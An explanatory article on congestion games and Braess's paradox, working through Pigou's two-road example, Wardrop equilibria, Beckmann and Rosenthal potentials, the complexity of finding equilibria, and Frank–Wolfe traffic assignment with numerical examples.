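# Congestion games and Braess's paradox: how selfish route choice slows everyone down

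## Why the quickest road for each driver can be slow for all

A congestion game is a mathematical model of people who share things that get worse as more people use them. Each player picks one or more resources, such as the roads on a route to work, and the delay on each resource depends only on how many players use it. Economists and traffic engineers have used such models since the 1950s to predict where traffic will go, and computer scientists later applied them to data travelling through networks. When all drivers take the quickest route open to them, many of them, and sometimes all of them, can end up with longer journeys than necessary. A new road can even lengthen every driver's journey. This is called Braess's paradox, after the mathematician Dietrich Braess, who described it in 1968.

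### Two roads and 1,000 drivers

The simplest example needs only two roads. Every morning 1,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a railway station. A wide road goes the long way round and takes 60 minutes however many people drive on it. A narrow road is direct but clogs up: when x drivers use it, each of them needs 60·x/1000 minutes. Five hundred drivers would get through in half an hour, and all 1,000 in an hour. (Ten drivers would need 36 seconds, which is absurd. A real road has a minimum driving time, and the example leaves it out to keep the arithmetic short.)

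The 1,000 drivers are the demand, the total traffic that has to get from an origin to a destination. A road's load is the amount of traffic on it, and its travel-time curve, often called its latency function, gives the travel time at each load. The wide road's curve is flat at 60 minutes. The narrow road's curve is a straight line that rises from zero to 60 minutes when all the drivers are on it.

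Suppose 700 people are on the narrow road. It takes 42 minutes, so anyone on the wide road can save almost 18 minutes by switching. With 800 or 900 drivers on the narrow road, switching still saves time, but less. The saving disappears only when the narrow road also takes 60 minutes, so all 1,000 drivers end up on it. Each drives for an hour, the same time it would take if the narrow road did not exist.

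A traffic pattern is an equilibrium if no driver could save time by changing route alone. If 500 of the drivers moved to the wide road together, their own trips would take no longer and the other 500 would get to the station in half the time. But no driver has a reason to move, because switching wouldn't make their own trip any faster.

That even split is also the optimum, the pattern with the lowest total travel time summed over all drivers. With x drivers on the narrow road the total, in minutes, is

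x·(60x/1000) + 60·(1000 − x) = 0.06x² − 60x + 60,000,

which is lowest at x = 500. The total is then 45,000 minutes, or 45 per driver, against 60,000 at the equilibrium.

| Drivers on the narrow road | Minutes on the narrow road | Average over all 1,000 drivers | Minutes one more driver on the narrow road adds to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 15 | 48.75 | 30 |
| 500 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| 750 | 45 | 48.75 | 90 |
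| 1,000 | 60 | 60 | 120 |

The last column shows where the time goes. Each extra driver on the narrow road slows everyone else on it by 0.06 minutes, or 3.6 seconds. That delay is too small to notice, but across about 1,000 people it adds up to an hour. Economists call it an externality because the driver imposes it on others and does not count it when choosing a road. The driver's own travel time plus that delay is the marginal cost, the time one more driver adds to the total. On the narrow road, the marginal cost is 0.06x + 0.06x = 0.12x minutes, twice the driver's own travel time. On the wide road, where an extra driver delays nobody, it is 60 minutes.

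Drivers compare travel times, so they keep moving to the narrow road until its travel time, 0.06x, reaches 60. A planner minimizing total travel time would compare how much each extra driver adds to that total, and would stop when 0.12x reaches 60, with half as much traffic on the narrow road. The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou made the general point about industrialists in *The Economics of Welfare*. They consider the private return on their resources and ignore the return to society, so their self-interest serves society only where the two returns coincide.

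At the optimum, the 500 drivers on the wide road still take an hour while the others take 30 minutes, so any driver on the wide road could save nearly half an hour by switching. If the drivers took turns, each would average 45 minutes over the weeks, but every morning the half assigned to the wide road would be tempted to switch.

### How much time selfish choice wastes

The price of anarchy, the usual measure of the loss, is total travel time at the worst equilibrium divided by total travel time at the optimum. In the example, it is 60,000/45,000, or 4/3.

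The definition includes the word "worst" because a network can have several equilibria. If we count the drivers one by one, the two roads have an equilibrium with 999 people on the narrow road and one on the wide road. The narrow road then takes 59.94 minutes, but the lone driver on the wide road would bring it back to 60 by joining, so he has no reason to switch. A model that counts drivers individually, each of whom affects the load, is atomic. A nonatomic model replaces them with a continuum of negligibly small drivers, and its only equilibrium here puts all the traffic on the narrow road. The two models differ by seconds for a rush hour of 1,000 cars, but they can differ greatly when there are very few drivers. If there are only two, and the narrow road takes 30 minutes for one of them and 60 for both, the optimum of one driver on each road is also an equilibrium, because the driver on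 the wide road would gain nothing by switching.

The price of anarchy also depends on the number of drivers. If only 500 people travel, they all take the narrow road, which is the best possible arrangement, so the ratio is 1. With 750 drivers it is 1.125. With 2,000 drivers, half use each road at equilibrium, everyone needs an hour, and the ratio is about 1.14. The ratio for these two roads is highest with the 1,000 drivers of the example. No nonatomic network whose travel-time curves are straight lines has a higher ratio than that, but steeper curves can make it much higher.

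In the case of 2,000 drivers, suppose the authorities widen the narrow road so that 1,500 cars rather than 1,000 can use it before it takes an hour. Another 500 drivers move over from the wide road, and everybody still needs 60 minutes. McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, gives the general rule that as long as anyone still uses the uncongested road, traffic shifts until the improved road is no quicker than before. Economists call this the Pigou–Knight–Downs paradox, partly after Anthony Downs, who in 1962 proposed a similar "law" for urban expressways at peak hours. It is milder than Braess's paradox because the new capacity leaves travel times unchanged instead of lengthening them.

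### The same game without roads

The reasoning does not depend on cars. A congestion game consists of players, resources, the combinations of resources each player may choose, and a cost for each resource that depends on how many players use it. A player's total cost is the sum of the costs of the resources they choose. Each driver in the two-road example chooses a single road, while a driver in a larger network would choose a chain of roads.

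Salant and Seegert (2015), in *Private Access Fees and Congestion*, describe fishermen who can go to one of several lakes or take a job at a low fixed wage. The more people fish a lake, the less each of them catches. The fishermen spread out until they earn as much at every lake as they would at the job. Their total earnings are lower than they could be, because each fisherman ignores how much his fishing reduces the others' catch. The job corresponds to the wide road, and the lakes to narrow ones.

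The requirement that only the number of users matters is restrictive, since a lorry holds up the traffic behind it more than a motorcycle does. The economists Beckmann and McGuire pointed out in *The Determination of Traffic in a Road Network* (1955) that heavier traffic in one direction at an intersection may hardly delay itself but greatly delay the vehicles that have to cross it. A model in which travel time on each road depends only on that road's traffic leaves out such effects.

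### From Pigou's carts to traffic models

*A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies* (Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney, 2004) traces the problem to an 1841 work by Kohl, but economists remember the version in the first edition of Pigou's book, from 1920, which takes a single paragraph and uses no numbers. Two roads lead from A to D, one through B and the other through C, and carts distribute themselves so that the "trouble" of driving is equal on both. Pigou observed that, in some circumstances, moving a few carts from B to C would greatly relieve those left on B and only slightly hinder those on C. A well-chosen tax on road B would then produce a better result than leaving drivers to choose for themselves.

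McDonald shows that Pigou used the two roads to defend a claim about taxing industries, although the example looks like an early case for charging drivers to use busy roads and many later writers have read it that way. In 1912 Pigou had claimed that a competitive industry with diminishing returns, where extra output costs more and more to produce, always produces too much, so the state should tax it. The American economist Allyn Young replied in 1913 that much of the rising expense is higher payment for land and other inputs. Such payments move money from one person to another without using anything up, so society loses nothing by them. Pigou accepted this objection where input prices rise, but kept his claim where the inputs themselves become less productive. He introduced the two roads to illustrate this second case.

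The roads were a poor illustration because Pigou had explicitly set externalities aside in that part of the book, and the delay on road B is purely an externality. His paragraph about them is sound by itself, but it has no bearing on whether wheat farmers grow too much wheat.

Frank Knight (1924) challenged the example in *Some Fallacies in the Interpretation of Social Cost*. In his version, trucks choose between a broad road with a poor surface, which never fills up, and a good but narrow road. They crowd onto the good road until it loses its advantage, just as Pigou's carts do. Knight argued that if somebody owned the good road, the owner would charge a rent that stopped further use at exactly the point that is best for society, so no tax would be needed.

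The earlier example supports his claim. Measured in minutes, the most a driver will pay to use the narrow road is the time it saves, which is 60 − 0.06x when x drivers use it. The owner's takings, x·(60 − 0.06x), are highest at x = 500, which is also the optimum. Salant and Seegert explain why. Whatever toll the owner sets, each driver's time and toll still add up to 60 minutes, so the takings equal the total time the road saves, and the toll that maximises one maximises the other. The drivers themselves are no better off than before. Salant and Seegert also show that this result depends on the broad road not congesting. If every road can congest and each has its own owner, the tolls generally miss the optimum unless the roads are identical.

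Knight therefore objected to Pigou's remedy and to how Pigou had used the example. He did not refute the result for roads that anyone can enter without paying, and most roads are of that kind. Pigou nevertheless dropped the paragraph from the second edition. The standard fourth edition of 1932 did not mention congested roads either, and in 1943 Howard Ellis and William Fellner dismissed the two-road example as irrelevant in their review of the controversy.

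Transport economists revived the two-road example. McDonald suspects that it helped that George Stigler and Kenneth Boulding reprinted Knight's article in 1952, in a collection widely used in American graduate schools. In 1954 A. A. Walters used the two roads to argue that the cost of a vehicle's journey should include the delay it causes to others, and he suggested a special licence for driving in central London during the day. London introduced a similar charge in 2003.

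Also in 1952, J. G. Wardrop stated the example's two ideas for any number of routes. His first criterion, which Boyce and colleagues quote, describes the equilibrium, in which all the routes in use between two places take the same time and no unused route would be quicker for a single vehicle. Researchers still call this a Wardrop equilibrium when there are very many drivers and each is a tiny part of the traffic. His second criterion describes the optimum, in which "the average journey time is a minimum".

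Beckmann and McGuire reached much the same notion of equilibrium from economics, defining it as a match between what drivers choose and the conditions their choices create. Suppose traffic on a road moves at 30 miles an hour when 600 vehicles an hour use it. If 700 drivers an hour find the road worth taking at that speed, traffic will grow and slow down. If only 500 do, traffic will speed up. The road is in equilibrium when exactly 600 find it worth taking at 30 miles an hour. Beckmann and McGuire accepted that real drivers also weigh fuel, danger and the nuisance of traffic, but they assumed that drivers minimise time alone because anything fuller was too hard to work with. They noted that this assumption can be checked on the road, since it implies that travel times should be equal on all the routes people use between the same two places.

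Their paper outlined a model of entire road networks in words; the mathematics is in a longer study they wrote with their colleague Christopher Winsten. *Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten, 1955) was a report for the RAND Corporation that Yale University Press published as a book the following year. Its model allowed for many origins and destinations and for people who stay at home when travel takes too long. Their main achievement was to show that the equilibrium of such a network is the traffic pattern that minimises a single function, which game theorists now call a potential. The combined result of thousands of separate decisions could therefore be found by solving one minimisation problem. They offered no procedure for solving it on a real network because they had concluded that the computers of the day were not powerful enough.

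## Describing a network and finding where traffic settles

To set up Beckmann's minimisation problem for a real network, an analyst needs a list of roads, a travel-time curve for each road and the demand between every origin and destination. The analyst's choices about each of these can change the answer, and an example with three roads can show most of those choices.

### Wardrop's condition on three roads

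Suppose 2,500 drivers travel from one town to another every morning. The first road takes 10 + a/100 minutes when a drivers use it, and the second takes 20 + b/200 minutes when b drivers use it. The third is a long detour that always takes 30 minutes.

Under Wardrop's condition, all routes in use take the same time and no unused route is quicker. In a network with many origins and destinations, the condition applies to each origin-destination pair separately. Commuters from the north of a city may need 20 minutes and those from the south 50, as long as nobody in either group has a quicker route.

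The condition does not show in advance which routes drivers will use. For a small network, the simplest method is to guess and check. *Transportation Network Analysis*, a graduate textbook (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025), describes the procedure, which is to choose a set of routes, solve for the loads that make their travel times equal, then check that no load is negative and that no route outside the set is quicker.

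Guess first that drivers use all three roads. Each must then take 30 minutes, which requires 2,000 drivers on the first road and 2,000 on the second. That leaves −1,500 for the third, so the guess is wrong. Now drop the third road, so that b = 2,500 − a:

10 + a/100 = 20 + (2,500 − a)/200

Multiplying by 200 gives 2,000 + 2a = 6,500 − a, so a = 1,500 and b = 1,000. Both roads take 25 minutes and the third would take 30, so no driver can save time by switching, and the pattern is an equilibrium.

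Which roads are used depends on how many people are driving. With 1,000 drivers or fewer, everyone would take the first road. With between 1,000 and 4,000, they would split between the first two. Beyond 4,000, every additional driver would take the detour, and everyone's journey would stay at 30 minutes.

### Drivers and demand

The calculation treated drivers as a continuous quantity, so an answer of 1,333.3 cars would have been acceptable. Boyles and colleagues compare this with structural engineering, where engineers don't model a steel beam atom by atom. One driver more or less changes the time on the first road by 0.6 seconds, and ignoring this difference lets the analyst use calculus. A model that counts individual drivers works better when there are few of them or each adds a lot of traffic, as with a dozen subjects in a laboratory or a handful of programs sharing a server.

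The example also fixed demand at 2,500, but some people stay at home or go somewhere else when the roads are slow. Suppose that 5,000 people would consider the trip and that 5,000 − 100t of them make it when it takes t minutes. At 25 minutes, 2,500 people travel, as before. If engineers widen the first road so that it takes 10 + a/200 minutes, the equilibrium travel time falls to 21.25 minutes with demand fixed at 2,500. If demand varies with travel time, 300 more people travel and the trip takes 22 minutes, so the fixed-demand model overstates the time saved by a quarter.

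The same theory can handle demand that varies with travel time. We can treat staying at home as a fourth "road" that takes e/100 minutes when e people choose it, and fix total demand at all 5,000 potential travellers. At the original equilibrium, 2,500 people are on this imaginary road, and it takes 25 minutes like the others. Beckmann and his colleagues built their model around variable demand. According to Boyce and colleagues, the researchers who first tried to compute equilibria in the late 1960s concentrated on fixed demand, and an efficient method for the general case came only with Suzanne Evans's work in the 1970s. Fixed demand is still a reasonable assumption for the short run, or for trips that people have to make anyway.

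Demand in a real city is a table with an entry for every pair of zones, and a large metropolitan area typically has a few thousand zones. Boyles and colleagues consider this table the hardest input to prepare, because roadside sensors count vehicles without recording where they started or where they are going. The counts alone can't determine the table, because the number of entries grows with the square of the number of zones, far faster than the number of roads with counters, so infinitely many tables fit the same counts. A table that reproduces today's traffic perfectly may still give quite wrong predictions when someone adds a road. Boyles and colleagues advise starting from a model of how people travel and using the counts only to adjust it.

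### Travel-time curves

Theorists often assume that travel time rises in a straight line with traffic, as in the example, because they can then solve the equations by hand and prove sharp results. On real roads, traffic hardly slows until the road is fairly full, and then it slows a great deal.

The most popular curve in traffic planning comes from the US Bureau of Public Roads, which published it in 1964. A road that takes t0 minutes when empty takes

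t0·(1 + 0.15·(v/c)^4)

minutes at load v, where c is its capacity. Computer scientists and network engineers often use 1/(u − x) instead, the average delay in a queue where x items arrive per second at random and the server can handle u. Roughgarden (2002), in *Selfish Routing*, a doctoral thesis on the theory of such networks, includes it among the standard curves. The table gives travel time as a multiple of the time on an empty road, with a straight line that agrees with the Bureau's curve at capacity.

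| Load as a share of capacity | Straight line | Bureau of Public Roads | Queueing curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.01 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.12 | 1.06 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.15 | infinite |
| 1.2 | 1.18 | 1.31 | undefined |
| 2 | 1.30 | 3.40 | undefined |

Only the queueing curve enforces the capacity. That is natural for data packets, but it causes trouble in a model of rush-hour traffic, where the vehicles may not all fit under the limits. Boyles and colleagues add that a curve that rises to infinity makes the equilibrium harder to compute.

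The Bureau's curve has the opposite defect, because it allows more traffic on a road than the road can carry. In one example, 7,000 vehicles an hour choose between a 20-minute road with a capacity of 4,400 and a 10-minute road with a capacity of 2,200. At equilibrium both roads take 21 minutes, but the model puts 3,624 vehicles an hour on the road that can carry only 2,200. The load in such a model is better understood as the number of vehicles trying to use the road in the period, which is harder to measure than the number that get through.

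The constants are also easy to misuse. The Bureau estimated 0.15 and 4 with c as the "practical capacity", the load at which speeds are about 15% below those on an empty road. That is about 80% of capacity in the modern sense, the greatest flow a road can sustain. Modellers who combine the old constants with modern capacities therefore underestimate congestion, a mistake Boyles and colleagues find surprisingly common. At full modern capacity, they would calculate that a trip takes 15% longer than on an empty road, when the correct figure is 37%.

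Recommended replacements for the constants differ. For freeways, using modern capacities, Horowitz recommended 0.83 and 5.5 in 1991, while Dowling and colleagues recommended 0.20 and 10 in 1997. At capacity, a trip takes 83% longer than on an empty road with the first pair and 20% longer with the second. To judge a forecast, a reader needs to know which constants it used and whether its loads and capacities cover the same period, since comparing a three-hour load with an hourly capacity gives meaningless results.

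### What a static model leaves out

All these curves belong to static models, which ignore how traffic changes over time. They give every vehicle on a road the same travel time, although the first cars of the rush hour meet little delay and later ones a lot. In a static model, an extra car slows everyone on the road, including those in front of it, whereas real drivers react mainly to the vehicles ahead.

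Static models also put the delay in the wrong place. Where a freeway loses a lane, the queue forms before the narrow stretch and traffic beyond it moves freely, but a travel-time curve assigns the delay to the narrow stretch itself. A long queue can also back up to the previous junction and block drivers who aren't going through the bottleneck, an effect that no curve based only on a road's own load can reproduce.

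According to Boyce and colleagues, Beckmann and his colleagues already thought the notion of a static equilibrium "somewhat limited". Dynamic models, which follow traffic every few seconds and can let drivers choose when to leave, repair most of these faults. But they require demand data for each part of the day and take much longer to run, and a single wrong capacity can produce false queues that spread errors across the network. They may also have no equilibrium, or several. Boyles and colleagues therefore see a case for running many static scenarios instead of one dynamic one when the data are uncertain. That seems right for comparing plans across a region, but much less so for predicting where a particular queue will end.

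### Why traffic minimises Beckmann's potential

Guessing which routes drivers will use is hopeless in a city. Beckmann's potential makes it unnecessary. For each road, integrate the travel-time curve from zero up to the road's load, then add up the results:

Φ = Σ ∫ t(s) ds, with s running from 0 to the road's load

For the three roads, with c drivers on the detour, this is

Φ = 10a + a²/200 + 20b + b²/400 + 30c.

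| Drivers on each road (a, b, c) | Minutes on each road | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500, 0, 0 | 35, 20, 30 | 56,250 |
| 2,000, 500, 0 | 30, 22.5, 30 | 50,625 |
| 1,500, 1,000, 0 | 25, 25, 30 | 48,750 |
| 1,000, 1,500, 0 | 20, 27.5, 30 | 50,625 |
| 1,500, 500, 500 | 25, 22.5, 30 | 51,875 |

The equilibrium has the lowest value. To see why a minimum must satisfy Wardrop's condition, move a tiny amount of traffic, δ, from one route to another between the same two places. Roads that belong to both routes keep their load. Each road that only the old route uses loses δ, so its integral shrinks by δ times its travel time. Each road that only the new route uses gains δ, so its integral grows by δ times its travel time. Altogether Φ changes by

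δ × (time on the new route − time on the old route).

If the new route were quicker, the move would lower Φ. No move can lower Φ at its minimum, so no driver has a quicker route available there.

The converse also holds. As long as travel times never fall when traffic increases, Φ is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards and never lies below a tangent. Start from a Wardrop equilibrium with loads x* and consider any other way, x, of carrying the same demand. Convexity gives

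Φ(x) ≥ Φ(x*) + Σ t(x*)·(x − x*).

The last sum is how much total travel time would change if drivers switched routes while the time on each road stayed the same. Everyone is already on a quickest route at those times, so the sum cannot be negative. Therefore, no traffic pattern has a lower Φ than the equilibrium.

If the drivers entered the roads one after another and each noted the travel time on entering, Φ would be the sum of those times. It omits the delay that later drivers cause to earlier ones, so minimising Φ does not, in general, minimise total travel time. In the example, Φ is 48,750 at equilibrium, while total travel time is 2,500 × 25 = 62,500 minutes. Boyles and colleagues prefer an analogy with potential energy, in which travel time pushes drivers off slow routes as gravity pulls a ball downhill, though they stress that no real force is at work.

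The proof assumes that each road's travel time depends only on its own traffic. Stella Dafermos showed in the early 1970s that a potential still exists when roads affect one another symmetrically, meaning that traffic on road A delays road B exactly as much as traffic on B delays A. This symmetry fails when a side street gives way to a main road. For such cases analysts drop the potential and use a variational inequality, which requires that no rearrangement of traffic would reduce total travel time if each road's travel time stayed at its current value. Boyce and colleagues credit Smith (1979) and Dafermos (1980) with this approach.

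### When there is exactly one equilibrium

If every travel-time curve is continuous, an equilibrium exists, because Φ is then continuous too and must reach a minimum on the closed and bounded set of possible traffic patterns. If every curve also rises strictly with load, the equilibrium load on each road is unique.

The second result is slightly weaker when curves have flat stretches. With two identical detours of 30 minutes and 5,000 drivers, 1,000 would have to use the detours, and any split between them would be an equilibrium. Roughgarden proves that every road still has the same travel time in all equilibria, so the total travel time is the same too. Both results can fail if a curve has a jump, as when a road suddenly becomes slow at a certain load.

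The equilibrium loads on the roads don't always determine how many drivers take each route. In an example from Boyles and colleagues, 60 drivers travel from A through B to C, with two roads on each leg. At equilibrium, 30 drivers take each road on the first leg, and on the second, 40 take the upper road and 20 take the lower. The 30 drivers who took the upper road to B might split on the second leg, with 20 on the upper road and 10 on the lower, or they might all stay on the upper road. Both versions produce the same loads and travel times, so both are equilibria, as is every mixture of the two.

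This matters when a planner wants to know who is using a road. The equilibrium does not determine which neighbourhoods a new freeway serves, or how many of its cars have just started and still have cold engines, which pollute more. The usual remedy is to assume that drivers who face the same choice between two stretches of road divide in the same proportions wherever they come from. In a model of the Chicago region with over 93 million equally quick routes, this rule cut the undetermined quantities from more than 90 million to 91. Boyles and colleagues admit that hardly anyone has checked the assumption against real traffic. Software still reports route-level results, but they deserve less trust than the loads.

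### Counting drivers one by one

In 1973 the economist Robert Rosenthal found a potential for a countable number of players. It replaces the integral with a sum. If n drivers use a road, add its travel time with one driver, with two drivers, and so on up to n, and then add the results for all roads:

Φ = Σ [t(1) + t(2) + … + t(n)]

When one driver switches routes, the sum for each road he leaves loses its last term, t(n), which is the time he was spending there. The sum for each road he joins gains a term, t(n + 1), which is the time he will now spend there. The sums for roads shared by both routes don't change, so the change in Φ equals the change in the driver's travel time.

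An equilibrium therefore always exists, and drivers can reach it without planning. Suppose they switch routes one at a time, and only when switching shortens their own trip. Each switch lowers Φ, so no arrangement can recur. Since there are finitely many arrangements, the drivers must eventually stop switching, which happens only when none of them can get a quicker trip by changing routes. The proof works for travel-time curves of any shape, including those with jumps.

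In the example, if all 2,500 drivers start on the first road, the trip takes 35 minutes. The first driver to switch to the second road needs 20.005 minutes there, which saves him 14.995 minutes and lowers Φ by the same amount. If every driver picks the best road available, switching ends after the thousandth switch, which saves only 0.01 minutes. There are then 1,500 drivers on the first road and 1,000 on the second, and Rosenthal's potential is 48,760, only 10 more than Beckmann's.

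Traffic may never settle, however, if the drivers differ. *Nash Equilibria, the Price of Anarchy and the Fully Mixed Nash Equilibrium*, a survey by Gairing, Lücking and colleagues, reports that some networks have no equilibrium when players differ in weight, as lorries and cars do, and each must choose a single route. An equilibrium still exists if the delay on each road is a straight-line function of its traffic. The survey also cites Igal Milchtaich's result that an equilibrium exists when drivers each pick one road and judge the delays differently, but that a series of switches, each an improvement for the driver who makes it, can lead back to where it began.

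### How long the switching takes

Players who keep switching to faster routes must eventually stop, but this can take a very long time. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved in 2004 that finding an equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete. PLS is a class of problems in which one can improve a solution step by step and quickly check whether any further step would help. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, and no known method solves them in polynomial time, meaning time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. According to *Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2020), some games have starting points from which the switching takes exponentially many steps, whatever order the players move in. Finding an equilibrium remains PLS-complete even on road networks where each road's delay curve is a straight line.

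Some cases are easier. If each player picks a single resource, as with parallel roads, the number of switches is at most polynomial, as *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (2024) notes. If all drivers share one origin and one destination, a standard minimum-cost flow algorithm finds an equilibrium in polynomial time, however complex the network. The hard cases are networks where drivers have different origins or destinations.

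Accepting an approximate equilibrium makes the problem easier only in special cases. Skopalik and Vöcking showed in 2008 that, for arbitrary curves, finding a pattern in which no driver could cut his time by more than some fixed factor is as hard as finding an exact equilibrium. *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (Caragiannis and Fanelli, 2011) gives a polynomial-time method for straight-line curves, but it guarantees only a factor slightly above two, so a driver might still be able to halve his journey time by switching. Chien and Sinclair obtained a better result for players who all have the same options. If one more user never multiplies a delay by more than a fixed factor, and players move only when they save at least a set percentage, the switching ends in polynomial time. *The complexity of approximate Nash equilibrium in congestion games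 with negative delays* (2011) shows that the problem becomes PLS-complete again once delays may also be negative.

Reaching these worst cases often takes elaborately constructed games. The simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programming, also has an exponential worst case but is fast in practice. Spielman and Teng explained this in 2004 by measuring its average running time on data with small random errors, and *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2023) applies the same idea to congestion games. The difficulty hardly affects models of city traffic that treat drivers as a continuum. The equilibrium is then the minimum of a convex function, and Roughgarden notes that standard methods find it in polynomial time to any desired accuracy.

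A more practical problem is that drivers don't switch roads one at a time. Rosenthal's proof covers sequences in which exactly one player moves per round, as *Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games* (2023) states explicitly. Suppose all 2,500 drivers are again on the first road, which takes 35 minutes, while the empty second road takes 20. If they all switch the next morning, the second road takes 32.5 minutes and the first, now empty, takes 10, so they all switch back the day after. Their travel time alternates between 35 and 32.5 minutes forever, although an equilibrium of 25 minutes exists. Each driver was right about how much time switching alone would save, but switching together raised Beckmann's potential from 56,250 to 65,625.

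Experiments are needed to show whether real drivers behave like this, but an algorithm can. The simplest fix is to move only some of the drivers each time. The method of successive averages sends half of all traffic to the currently quickest routes in the first round, a third in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on. In the example, the load on the first road goes from 2,500 to 1,250, 1,667, 1,250 and then 1,500, which is the equilibrium. The method reaches the exact equilibrium here by luck, but its shrinking steps prevent endless swings.

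### Computing the equilibrium of a city

The Frank–Wolfe method replaces the fixed fractions with a calculated one. Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published it in 1956 as a general optimisation technique, LeBlanc and colleagues applied it to traffic in 1975, and it became the workhorse of planning software. It works as follows:

1. Find the quickest route for every origin and destination on empty roads, and put all the demand on those routes.
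2. Compute the travel time on every road at the present loads, x.
3. Find the quickest routes at these times, and work out the loads, y, that would result if everybody took them.
4. Choose the fraction λ of traffic to move, between 0 and 1, that makes Φ as small as possible along the line from x to y.
5. Replace x with x + λ(y − x), and return to step 2 until the loads are close enough to equilibrium.

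Step 3 gives a useful direction because the target y has the lowest possible total travel time at current road times. Unless x is already an equilibrium, a small move towards y therefore lowers Φ. Step 4 comes down to one equation with one unknown,

Σ t(x + λ(y − x))·(y − x) = 0,

and a computer can solve it by repeatedly halving the interval in which λ must lie. In the example, x puts all 2,500 drivers on the first road and y puts them all on the second. The equation becomes 35 − 25λ = 20 + 12.5λ, so λ = 0.4, and a single step leads to the equilibrium. No step requires a list of all possible routes, which would be astronomically long for a city.

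Finding where traffic settles takes more work on larger networks. On a test network with seven roads and two pairs of origins and destinations, Boyles and colleagues measured how much longer the average trip took than the quickest one available at the time. Successive averages needed 11 rounds to cut this excess to one minute and 332 rounds to cut it to a hundredth of a minute. After one step, the excess was 68 minutes with successive averages and under 3 minutes with Frank–Wolfe.

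Frank–Wolfe then slows down too. Each step moves toward an extreme pattern in which all drivers on a given trip take the same route, so the algorithm zigzags as it nears equilibrium. It also moves the same fraction of traffic for every trip, including those already near equilibrium. "Conjugate" versions choose a better target by taking earlier directions into account. These versions are still in use. *Urban Congestion Patterns under High Electric Vehicle Penetration* (2026) uses one for ten US cities, and *Progressive Lower Bound Evaluation for Urban Road Renovation Scheduling* (2026) uses another. Newer algorithms track individual routes, or a loop-free network of roads for each origin. They reach high precision much faster but need more memory and are harder to program.

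The precision needed depends on the purpose and is usually measured by the relative gap. This is the amount by which total travel time at the computed loads exceeds what it would be if everyone could use the currently quickest routes without slowing them, divided by the latter. The gap is zero at equilibrium, and Boyles and colleagues consider a value between 0.0001 and 0.000001 small enough for most practical purposes.

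Li, Chen and Jin (2026), in *Certified benefit intervals for network changes under user equilibrium*, show that stopping at the looser end of that range can give misleading results. The benefit of a new road is a small difference between two large totals, each with its own error. When the researchers stopped the calculation at a relative gap of 0.0001, the estimated benefits of 25 of 55 road schemes missed the accuracy they required.

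Pigou's two roads, with their 1,000 drivers, show how a small relative gap can hide a larger error in travel time. Suppose a computer wrongly leaves ten drivers on the wide road, so the narrow road takes 59.4 minutes instead of 60. Total travel time is then 59,406 minutes, against 59,400 if everyone could take the narrow road at that speed, which gives a relative gap of about 0.0001. But the true total is 60,000 minutes, so the estimate based on the quickest routes is 1% too low. The error is proportional to the number of misplaced drivers, while the gap is proportional to the square of that number, so halving the error requires cutting the gap to a quarter. An error of this size could hide the benefit of a scheme that saves 0.1% of a region's travel time, or make the scheme appear harmful.

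The UK's Department for Transport advises that a scheme's benefit, as a share of all travel costs in the network, should ideally be at least ten times the relative gap. In the two-road case, a benefit of 0.1% would pass that test even though the error would be ten times as large as the benefit. Li and colleagues instead compute an interval that is certain to contain the true benefit, and refine it until it is narrow enough. In a blind test on 72 schemes, their method reached the required accuracy every time.

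## Finding the best traffic pattern and bounding the loss

An equilibrium calculation shows where traffic will settle, but not how much time better routing could save. An analyst can find the possible saving by computing the best traffic pattern for the same network and comparing it with the equilibrium. If the data are too poor for that, theorems about the price of anarchy still give an upper bound on the loss, and most of these theorems require only the shape of the travel-time curves.

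### The optimum equalises marginal cost

When x drivers use a road, they spend x·t(x) minutes on it altogether. One more driver raises this total by its derivative,

t(x) + x·t'(x),

where t'(x) is the slope of the travel-time curve. This is the marginal cost from Pigou's example, the driver's own time plus the delay to others, now written for any curve. The marginal cost of a route is the sum over its roads.

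As with Beckmann's potential, we can test a pattern by moving a tiny amount of traffic, δ, from one route to another. Total travel time changes by

δ × (marginal cost of the new route − marginal cost of the old route).

At the optimum, no such move can lower the total. All routes in use between two places must therefore have the same marginal cost, and no unused route can have a lower one. This is Wardrop's condition with marginal cost in place of travel time. A pattern that meets it is sure to be optimal if x·t(x) is convex for every road, as it is when t(x) is a straight line, the Bureau of Public Roads curve or the queueing curve. If t(x) rises steeply and then levels off, x·t(x) may not be convex, and a pattern that meets the condition may then be only a local optimum.

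The three roads in the earlier example take 10 + a/100, 20 + b/200 and 30 minutes, so their marginal costs are 10 + a/50, 20 + b/100 and 30. All three equal 30 when a = 1,000 and b = 1,000, which leaves 500 of the 2,500 drivers for the detour.

| Road | Drivers at equilibrium | Minutes | Marginal cost | Drivers at the optimum | Minutes | Marginal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,500 | 25 | 40 | 1,000 | 20 | 30 |
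| Second | 1,000 | 25 | 30 | 1,000 | 25 | 30 |
| Detour | 0 | 30 | 30 | 500 | 30 | 30 |

Total travel time is 62,500 minutes at equilibrium, an average of 25 per driver, and 60,000 minutes at the optimum, an average of 24. The price of anarchy is therefore about 1.04. Going from equilibrium to the optimum only moves 500 drivers from the first road to the detour. Their trips become 5 minutes longer, while the 1,000 drivers who stay on the first road each save 5 minutes.

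No selfish driver would take the detour, because both other roads are quicker, so an equilibrium model gives the same answer with or without it. An analyst who leaves it out for that reason when looking for the optimum will put 1,167 drivers on the first road and 1,333 on the second. The average time is then 24.33 minutes, which misses a third of the possible saving. The search for an optimum therefore has to include some roads that today's drivers ignore.

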